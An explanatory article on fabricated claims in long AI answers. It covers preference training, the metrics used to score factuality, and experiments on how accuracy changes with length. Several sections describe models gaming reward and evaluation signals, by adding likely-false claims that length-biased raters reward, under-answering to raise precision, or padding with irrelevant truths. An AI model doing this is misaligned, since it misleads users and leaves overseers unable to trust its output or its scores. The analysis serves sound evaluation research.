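# Length and engagement incentives as a cause of fabricated content in long AI answers

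## Long answers, preference training and invented claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question at almost any length, and their long answers often mix true statements with invented ones. Researchers usually call the invented statements hallucinations. For example, a four-paragraph biography of a minor scientist may give the right profession and university but include a prize the scientist never won.

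One suspected cause of invented claims in long answers is preference training. Developers take a model that already writes fluently and adjust it towards the answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. If those judges prefer long, detailed answers and seldom check the details, the training may reward invention. This explanation is plausible, but several other causes could produce the same error, such as a false prize in a biography, and they call for different remedies.

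### What counts as a fabrication

Take a made-up case. Someone gives a model a short encyclopaedia entry on a fictional botanist, Marta Helvig, and asks for a biography based on it. The model writes:

> Marta Helvig was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1921. She studied at the University of Oslo, catalogued the mosses of Svalbard, kept bees and won the Royal Botanical Medal. She died in Paris in 1990.

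A claim is one checkable statement from an answer. This answer has ten: that Helvig was Norwegian, that she was a botanist, her place and year of birth, her university, the mosses, the bees, the medal, and her place and year of death. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use the same unit, which they call an "atomic fact", in *FActScore*, a method for scoring long answers. They prefer it to the sentence because one sentence can be partly true. The second sentence about Helvig is an example if the entry confirms everything in it except the medal.

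Suppose the entry confirms eight of the ten claims but places her death in Tromsø and does not mention a medal. The death in Paris and the medal are then both fabrications. A fabrication is a claim stated as fact that is false, or that has no support in the document or image the answer is supposed to describe. If the model had been writing from memory rather than describing the entry, the medal might be real but missing from the entry, and a checker would need a fuller source before calling it a fabrication. For this reason, Min and colleagues judge every claim against a chosen source and do not try to settle what is true in general.

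If an answer makes T claims and F of them are supported, its factual precision is F/T and its detail level is F. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 therefore has a precision of 80% and a detail level of 8. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also measure detail this way in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They explain that a word count would not work because a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims.

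Coverage is the share of the items a good answer should include that actually appear in it, so measuring it requires a list of those items. If an expert lists fourteen items for a short biography of Helvig and the answer includes seven, coverage is 50%. The missing items include her textbook and the herbarium she ran. The answer's statements about bees are true but don't count towards coverage, because the expert did not ask for them. Nobody has such a list for most open questions, and Chen and colleagues say that automatic checks concentrate on precision because it is difficult to find all the relevant facts.

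Small changes to the answer move these measures in different directions:

| Version of the answer | Length | Claims | Detail level | Factual precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 37 words | 10 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| Only "Marta Helvig was a Norwegian botanist" | 6 words | 2 | 2 | 100% | 14% |
| With general praise added | about 60 words | 10 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| With six invented honours added | about 60 words | 16 | 8 | 50% | 50% |

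The six-word version is an example of under-answering, which means reducing false claims by making fewer claims of any kind. Its precision is perfect, but it is nearly useless. The last two versions are the same length, but only one contains new false claims.

### The training sequence

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that no statement in that text is labeled true or false, and that the model learns only from examples of fluent language. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about other capitals.

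Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers show the model prompts with good answers and train it to predict those answers, again word by word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of the sequence, used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labellers wrote the answers for InstructGPT. Stronger models now write most such answers, according to Lambert.

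The third stage, preference training, is any training that moves a model towards preferred answers. It starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled to show which answer a person or a model preferred. Developers can use these pairs in two ways.

The older way goes through a reward model, a separate model that learns from the pairs to give any new answer a single score. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

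$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the scores go to answers that the model is producing during the training itself, this is online reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common algorithm for it, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model is only an approximation to what people want, and hard optimisation tends to turn up answers that score well without being good.

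The newer way is DPO, direct preference optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on the pairs with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

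Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. The quantity falls as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{ref}$ for the chosen answer grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

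Neither procedure evaluates individual claims. Any training signal about truth has to come from the label, which applies to the whole answer. If a rater prefers a ten-claim biography of Helvig to a four-claim one, training reinforces the claim about the medal along with the claims about the mosses. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only had to be preferred to the alternative.

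Many developers now also add reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and some then merge several specialised models into one. Those automatic checks do not work for a biography. Chen and colleagues point out that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying a long factual answer, so developers still rely on preferences or automated judges for open-ended questions.

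### How a rater could reward invention

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) suggest that standard preference training may encourage invented claims because its rewards often favour longer, more detailed answers, and a single score for all of an answer's qualities gives too little weight to factual accuracy.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the incentive concrete. A rater gives an answer 1 point for each claim and takes off 5 points for each false claim that the rater notices. Consider one further claim that the model could add. Let p be the probability that it is true, and d the probability that the rater notices a falsehood. The claim earns its point in any case. It costs 5 points only if it is false, which has probability 1 − p, and the rater also notices, which has probability d. On average, adding the claim gains

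$$1 - 5d(1-p),$$

and this is positive whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/(5d).

With a rater who notices one falsehood in five (d = 0.2), the gain is p, so every claim with any chance of being true is worth adding. With a rater who notices four in five (d = 0.8), the gain is 4p − 3, so only claims with p above 0.75 are worth adding. The deterrent effect depends on the penalty multiplied by the rate of detection, so at d = 0.2 a penalty of 5 deters no more than a penalty of 1 from a rater who catches every falsehood.

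Suppose the model has 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true and 10 more that are each 30% likely. On average, an answer with only the first 20 has 19 true claims and 1 false one, while an answer with all 30 has 22 true and 8 false. Factual precision drops from 95% to 73%. The careless rater gives the short answer 19 points and the long one 22. The careful rater gives them 16 and −2. The long answer has three more true claims, so a developer who shortens it loses some useful content along with the inventions.

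No real rater adds up points like this, and d surely varies from claim to claim. It is probably lowest for obscure details, which are also the details a model is most likely to get wrong. The model doesn't have to calculate p. If it produces some longer and some shorter answers, the training strengthens whichever kind scored better. With careful raters, the same training would discourage guesses. Whether preference training adds false claims in practice is therefore an empirical question that depends on how real raters and reward models behave.

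The illustration depends on both length bias and the length effect. Length bias is the tendency of raters, judges or reward models to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. The length effect is the fall in factual precision as a model writes more on one subject. Some papers call both "length bias", but either can occur without the other. If raters favour long answers from a model that knows enough to fill them, its answers can grow longer without becoming less accurate. A model with a strong length effect will invent claims for any user who asks for two thousand words, whatever its raters preferred. A preference for length leads to fabrication only where the extra claims are less accurate than the earlier ones.

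A rater may pick the longer answer because it is better, not because of length bias. Where raters do favor length itself, the bias also distorts comparisons between finished models. Developers often report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If the judge is biased toward length, a model can raise its win rate just by writing more.

An engagement signal is a measure of user response, such as thumbs-up ratings, votes, clicks or return visits, that developers use to train or select models. Lambert describes chat products that collect thumbs up and down or show users two answers side by side. Some companies may train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Selection can have the same effect as training, though more slowly, because the company keeps the version that users liked.

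The worry about d is, if anything, greater here, because people usually ask a question when they do not know the answer, and someone who has never heard of Marta Helvig is unlikely to spot a false medal. Other signals, such as return visits, might penalise falsehoods that a thumbs-up rewards, because a user who later discovers the error may not come back. It is also hard to tell cause from effect in long conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised fine-tuning, raises the possibility that users talk longer with a model because they already prefer it.

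### Rival causes

At least three other causes could produce the same fabrications. A model may run out of facts it knows and continue with plausible inventions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because rare, arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. Developers may also have fine-tuned the model on facts it did not know, and so taught it to make baseless claims. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests this conjecture. Finally, the tests developers use to compare models may reward guessing, since most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

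The first cause, gaps in knowledge left by pretraining, exists before any rater sees an answer. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's hallucination rate for arbitrary facts, which is the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. Preference training cannot have created these gaps, but it could affect how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so this cause and the rater's incentive may well act together.

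Unfamiliar facts are harder to separate from length bias, because they can enter through the preference data. When a stronger model or a person with reference books wrote the preferred answers, those answers may contain facts that the model in training lacks. Gekhman and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, but they mention that their findings may be relevant to DPO for this reason.

Test scoring creates nearly the same incentive as the careless rater. A guess gains p on average and a blank gains nothing, which is the same average gain as adding a claim at d = 0.2. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". But this incentive applies to one-word answers as much as to long ones, and removing all length bias from the preference data would not remove it.

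A rise in false claims after preference training therefore has more than one possible explanation. To show that rewarding length causes the rise, an experimenter would have to keep the facts in the training data the same and change only how much the reward favours longer answers.

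## Measuring fabrication without rewarding short or padded answers

An experiment like that needs a count of invented claims that doesn't simply rise and fall with the length of the answer. Most published measures of long answers use the same procedure. A program splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own, searches for evidence, has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and turns the verdicts into a score. Every step introduces some error. The choice of score matters most for length, because different scores can rank a short answer above or below a long one based on the same verdicts.

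### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Min and colleagues' FActScore splits up every sentence, as in the Marta Helvig example, and so does SAFE, a later method that extends the idea beyond biographies. This works for biographies, where nearly every phrase is a fact, but it produces many useless claims from other kinds of answer. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from SAFE's output, including "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims taken from a description of a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Claims like these are almost always true, so an answer full of them gains precision without telling the reader anything.

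VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only checkable claims about a single event or state, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Some statements cannot be split into separate claims. One example in the same paper is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A checker can confirm that he won and that he has the reputation without knowing whether the win led to the reputation.

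A claim such as "She won the Royal Botanical Medal" can't be looked up until a name replaces the pronoun. FActScore skips this step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that this makes a claim about who directed "the film" impossible to check, because nothing identifies the film. SAFE rewrites every claim in a separate step. VeriScore fills in the missing names while splitting the text into claims, by showing the model up to three sentences before the one being split and one sentence after it.

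The methods differ most in how they search for evidence. FActScore compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might correctly name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a single search query and reads up to ten results. BAFE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, first checks claims against a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search only for the claims that fail there.

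A language model then judges the claim against the evidence. To test how often search results are conclusive, Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims from the results alone. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted 9. They were inconclusive for the other 135, mostly because part of the claim did not appear in any result. VeriScore labels both inconclusive and contradicted claims "unsupported", so when the evidence comes from the open web, an unsupported claim is only a suspected fabrication.

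*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore by having two people label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If a checker with those error rates accepts 80 of 100 claims, people would accept about 78 of those 80 and 7 of the 20 it rejected, so the true precision is about 85% rather than 80%.

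A search-based checker may wrongly reject true claims more often in long answers than in short ones. This would happen if long answers contain more obscure details and search engines return less about them. The checker would then exaggerate the effect of length on fabrication. A human audit can detect the problem if it samples rejected claims from both long and short answers.

### Cost and agreement with people

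Zhao and colleagues tested three of the methods on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority judgment counted as correct. The VeriScore figures in the last row come from other work, so they are only loosely comparable.

| Method | Evidence for each claim | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
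| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Five Google searches | 84.48% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |
| VeriScore | One Google search, up to ten results | 84% (300 claims, Amatya and colleagues) | $2.60 (2024 prices) | 2 minutes |

The VeriScore cost is what Song and colleagues paid to check 400 answers with commercial models, divided by 400. They also trained smaller open models that can check answers without those fees. The time comes from Chen and colleagues, who cut it to under five seconds by checking all of an answer's claims in parallel.

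FActScore's 70% understates its accuracy because Min and colleagues designed it to measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while Zhao's annotators could use any source. When Min and colleagues compared their automatic version with people who also used Wikipedia, it estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. But wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a method can be good enough to rank models and still be poor at identifying which claims in an answer are false. That matters to anyone who wants to correct individual claims or train on them.

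Agreement rates also depend on the mix of claims. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a checker that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Amatya and colleagues avoided this by drawing equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. This made the test harder, and their two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims. Amatya and colleagues' 84% agreement rate is therefore not evidence that VeriScore is worse than BAFE.

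The evidence used to check an answer can affect its score more than the choice of model being tested. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of those models changed. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the evidence source and the judge are the same.

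For biographies and encyclopaedic topics, BAFE has the best published agreement at a modest price. VeriScore suits answers that mix facts with advice or opinion. If the model was summarising a document, neither tool needs to search, because the summary can be checked against the document. Human checking is still affordable for an audit. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023.

### How each score can mislead

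After judging the claims, an evaluator has to reduce the verdicts to a number. The table compares three answers to the same question, one brief and cautious, one of moderate length, and one long and careless. The F1@K columns give a combined score, explained below, for two values of K.

| Answer | False claims | Precision | Detail level | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true, 0 false | 0 | 100% | 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
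| 20 true, 2 false | 2 | 91% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 60 true, 30 false | 30 | 67% | 60 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Scoring by precision favors the shorter, five-claim answer, and models do learn to say too little. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FAITH, a method meant to improve factuality, and its biographies shrank to an average of 0.6 claims, 0.4 of them supported. It still had the highest precision of any model in the comparison, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the model without this training.

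Answers with no claims also cause a problem, because their precision is zero divided by zero. On a set of general factual questions, Amatya and colleagues found that the FAITH model's precision was 10.1% when they counted such answers as zero and 78.1% when they excluded them. FActScore excludes refusals by definition. In the original study, ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and its predecessor InstructGPT declined 0.5%, so the two models' scores did not cover exactly the same people.

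The answer with thirty false claims scores best on detail level, because that measure doesn't count false claims. Amatya and colleagues' results include a milder, real example. After training with another method, KnowRL, the model's supported claims per answer on the general questions rose from 19.9 to 20.8, while its unsupported claims rose from 9.5 to 12.3.

An answer can also be padded with true claims. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, with a caveat that the model had few details, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail level. SAFE filters out irrelevant claims, but VeriScore and BAFE don't. Zhao and colleagues dropped the filter because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in ordinary model output, and Song and colleagues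 found that SAFE's version removed good claims.

Those objections are reasonable for a model that hasn't been trained to improve the score. For one that has, a filter is much more useful, though it overcorrects. Among models that gave long answers, Amatya and colleagues' filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the general questions. Their human audit found that the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

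F1@K tries to balance precision against quantity. K is the number of supported claims that the user wants, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* puts it, and an answer with fewer loses marks in proportion. With F supported claims out of T and precision P = F/T, as before,

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{F}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and the score is 0 if F is 0. Here $R_K$ stands in for coverage when there is no list to check against.

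With K = 64, the answer with 20 true and 2 false claims has precision P = 20/22 ≈ 0.91 and recall $R_K$ = 20/64 ≈ 0.31, and their harmonic mean is about 0.47. The answer with 60 true and 30 false claims has P ≈ 0.67 and $R_K$ ≈ 0.94, with a harmonic mean of about 0.78. The second answer scores much higher even though it contains fifteen times as many false claims.

A little algebra shows why. As long as F is below K, the formula simplifies to

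$$F_1@K = \frac{2F}{T+K}.$$

Adding one more claim, true with probability p, raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/(T + K), which is half the current score. At a score of 0.47, a model gains on average from adding any claim with more than a 23% chance of being true. At 0.78, the threshold is 39%. A model that maximised this score would therefore add claims it rated as probably false. Above K, a further claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than, roughly, the average claim already in the answer.

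K therefore determines how much a model gains by guessing. The shorter of these two answers ranks higher when K is below 28, and the longer one ranks higher when K is above it. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models made in each kind of task, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday ChatGPT conversations. But adding a model that makes many claims to the comparison raises K for all the others. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes can move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

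Some tasks have a natural K. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation (2025)* gives the model a list of claims to include and sets K to the length of the list. In other tasks, choosing K means judging how long answers should be. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their results, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and another scored 56.0, and they attribute the lower score to shorter answers.

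An all-or-nothing score is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, or with no false claim. It is easy to understand, and for medical or legal advice a single error may well spoil the answer. But it automatically penalises length. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is free of error 82% of the time and an answer with fifty only 36% of the time, although their expected precision is the same. Errors after the first also make no difference to the score. Min and colleagues object that an answer that is two-thirds right gets zero, the same as one that is 10% right. Optimising a model for this score should therefore favour short answers and, where one error is already likely, do little to discourage more.

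Measuring coverage requires a checklist of facts that an answer should include. *Beyond Precision (2026)* builds one automatically by extracting facts from documents that a search returns for the question. Facts missing from those documents can't count towards coverage, and a false claim about something not on the list doesn't lower the coverage score. A long answer also has more chances to include each item.

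OpenAI corrects for answer length in HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which a grader marks answers against a list of criteria. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), answers lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The older GPT-5.5, whose answers are about 550 characters longer, scores higher than GPT-6 Astra before the correction (58.4 to 56.9) but lower after it (56.5 to 58.3).

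*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation (2026)* raises the different objection that a flat list of yes-or-no items can't express the order or grouping of facts. An account of a coup could include every event on the list in the wrong order and still receive full marks.

### A minimum report

Since a model can improve any one of these numbers in a bad way, a fair comparison needs several of them side by side:

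- false claims per answer, which is the quantity a reader actually meets;
- factual precision;
- detail level, after removing repeated and off-topic claims;
- coverage, against a checklist that someone wrote before seeing the answers;
- win rate against the older model, as a check on whether the answers are still useful.

A model that under-answers makes fewer false claims, but its detail level and coverage also fall. Padding with irrelevant truths keeps precision high without raising coverage. F1@K is a reasonable additional metric if the report states K and keeps it fixed.

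Models should be compared on answers of the same length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old model makes 2.0 false claims per 300-word answer and a new one makes 1.2 per 150-word answer. If both make 1.5 when asked for 200 words, the whole improvement comes from brevity. The reduction may still be useful, but a word limit in the prompt would have achieved it without any training.

The simplest way to match answer lengths is to specify a length in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues kept the question the same and added an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Models don't always comply, so the evaluator has to measure the actual lengths and compare answers of similar length. The evaluator should also report results at each model's usual length, because those are the answers users will get. Win rates should be reported both ways too, because judges tend to prefer longer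 answers.

For others to trust the result, the evaluation should report refusals separately and give both models the same prompts. The uncertainty estimate should come from resampling prompts, not claims, because the claims in one answer are about one subject and tend to be right or wrong together. Running the checker twice is also worthwhile, because Amatya and colleagues found that two runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

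### What developers have published

OpenAI's recent system cards, which report safety tests of new models, contain some of these numbers. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an automatic grader with web access checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The chart of results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, is unusually helpful because it includes the number of correct claims per answer. The last column here is a rough calculation from the other figures.

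| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

OpenAI doesn't mention holding length constant in the test, and both new models made fewer claims than the models they replaced. Brevity is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, cutting GPT-4o's answers from 500 words to 100 raised precision by about four points. In OpenAI's test, gpt-5-thinking gained eight points over o3 while making about 15% fewer claims. The evidence is weaker for gpt-5-main, which gained three points over GPT-4o but gave 13% fewer correct claims, so its error rate may be lower partly because it left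 things out. The grader agreed with people on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader caught more errors than the people did.

The same card has results on public prompts that call for long answers. These prompts are FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's questions, which GPT-4 wrote about particular objects, such as people and places, and about broader concepts. OpenAI had o3 list the relevant claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten, so o3 graded its own answers as well as those of the newer models.

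In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 0.7% to 1.0% on the three sets of prompts, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% for o3. The gap was widest on biographies written from memory, at 3.7% compared with 24.2% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Neither chart includes the number of correct claims or refusals. A model that wrote two safe sentences about an obscure person would score very well, so the error rates alone can't rule out that a model made fewer errors by saying less.

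For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The card reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error, but the section on hallucinations describes no adjustment for length. The card does adjust for length on HealthBench, where longer answers tend to score higher. Astra's answers to those health questions averaged 1,760 characters, and Sol's averaged 1,764. If the two models' answers to the flagged conversations were also equally long, brevity would not explain Astra's lower error rate.

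## How accuracy changes with length, and how long answers differ from short ones

Long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal research, found that models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This probably reflects the models' abilities, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for models that read chest X-rays, outputs with a hallucination were longer, averaging 1,297 characters compared with 402 for outputs without one. But the benchmark mixes open-ended requests with narrow questions, and length did not predict errors among the narrow questions. Isolating the effect of length requires an experiment that changes length and holds everything else constant.

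### Changing only the requested length

Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, requesting the same five lengths as before, from 100 to 500 words. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from science, the humanities and social science. The model always output the most likely next word, which removed random variation between runs, and they checked the claims with BAFE.

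In the biographies, factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages hide how much weaker the added text is, because a 500-word biography still includes the easy claims that fill a 100-word one. With F supported claims out of T, as before, the precision of the added text is

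$$\frac{F_{500}-F_{100}}{T_{500}-T_{100}}.$$

If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the accuracy of the extra claims in the longer biographies is (5 × 90.5 − 94.5)/4 = 89.5%. The result changes little, to 89.2%, if filler means that the longer biographies have only four times as many claims. The last two columns of the table assume 20 claims per 100 words.

| Subject | Precision at 100 words | Precision at 500 words | Precision of the added 400 words | False claims at 100 words | False claims at 500 words |
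|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Other subjects | 98.1% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 0.4 | 3.1 |

The longer biography has 8.4 more false claims than the shorter one. About 4.4 of them would have appeared even if precision had stayed at 94.5%, because the longer answer makes five times as many claims. The fall in precision accounts for the other 4.0. The added text also contains about 72 true claims, so a reader who wants detail may accept the extra errors. Even the careful rater in the earlier illustration, who gains from any claim with more than a 75% chance of being true, would on average prefer the longer biography.

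Most of the decline seems to come early. On the same assumption, precision is 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the next three hundred. These are not successive parts of one text, because GPT-4o writes each biography separately, but a separate measurement also found an early drop. In biographies of unrestricted length, precision was 97.1% for the opening sentence and 90.8% for the rest. An opening sentence usually gives a nationality and a profession, which are hard to get wrong.

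By these figures, if preference training only lengthened GPT-4o's biographies from 200 words to 500, the number of false claims would roughly triple, but precision would fall by less than two points. Length alone therefore would not explain a much larger fall in precision.

### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three ways that length might reduce accuracy. An early error might cause later ones, the growing text might make the model less accurate, or the model might use up its high-confidence facts and continue with doubtful ones.

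To see whether errors spread, they turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported claim. They then calculated how well the value at one position predicts the value k positions later:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1d_{1+k} + d_2d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the value for claim t minus the average for that biography, and N is the biography's number of claims. The coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight apart. If 9.5% of all claims are false, a coefficient of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 19% of the time after a false claim and 9% after a true one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar value, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave 0.18. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, which could produce some of this correlation without one error causing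 the next.

They also altered facts in the first sentence of biographies GPT-4o had written, for example changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from the altered sentence. The changes lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.08% to 82.95%, but the second sentence's precision barely changed, from 92.01% to 91.50%. Taken as a whole, the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate with the planted errors (91.17% against 90.79%) and contained slightly fewer claims (58.6 on average against 60.4).

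This is good evidence that a small early error does little harm, but few other false claims would follow from a wrong birth date. An opening that wrongly called Ford a marine biologist might have led to many more.

To test the effect of preceding text, the experiment had the model write two sections in one answer. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second always covered the person's career in 200 words. Several hundred words of preceding text made no visible difference to the precision of the career section, the only section scored. Its precision went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section grew to about 450.

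The test of whether GPT-4o runs out of knowledge about a topic kept each answer at 400 words and varied how many of them went to each topic. In one arrangement, for example, GPT-4o wrote one answer on a person's early life and another on the person's career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each spent 200 words on early life and 200 on career, in opposite orders. Both arrangements produced 400 words on each topic in total. Precision was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. Of the three pairs of topics, early life and personal life showed the largest difference, with 82.49% for one topic per answer and 85.35% for two.

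Accuracy depends much more on how many words the model has to write about each topic than on the answer's total length. A developer who needs long answers should therefore lose less accuracy by asking for more topics than by asking for more about each one.

It is less certain that the model had run out of knowledge, because Zhao and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's internals and inferred this from its output. Some of that output fits the idea well. For example, when asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o wrote about the "vibrant and culturally rich environment of Southern California".

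A shortage of facts doesn't explain another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, in which GPT-4o had a date for an appointment but gave a different one in a longer answer. In its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, he is chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version he is appointed in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues count as an error.

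### Newer models and contrary results

No published study appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' exact design on the leading models of 2026. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which studies systems that answer from retrieved documents, comes closest. One of its experiments varies the length of the answers while keeping the documents and the model the same. GPT-5.1 judged how faithful each answer was to the documents. On questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, longer answers were clearly less faithful, with a correlation of −0.56. On two other sets of questions, the correlations were about −0.25 and could have arisen by chance. Concise answers also scored better than verbose ones overall, but verbose answers scored better after a statistical correction for length.

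That experiment is weaker evidence than Zhao and colleagues' in one respect, because its correlations compare different questions within the same prompt setting. A hard question could therefore make an answer both longer and less faithful. The experiment still suggests that the length effect extends beyond facts recalled from memory to answers based on a retrieved passage, which can also run out of relevant material.

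*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports the most fabrication when models edited the shortest texts. The models were editing doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When it had more than 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on the short replies. Mistral's model scored 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones, while Gemini stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. The edited short replies were presumably still shorter than the edited long ones, so total length cannot explain this result. The amount of material the models added explains it better, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues concluded about topics.

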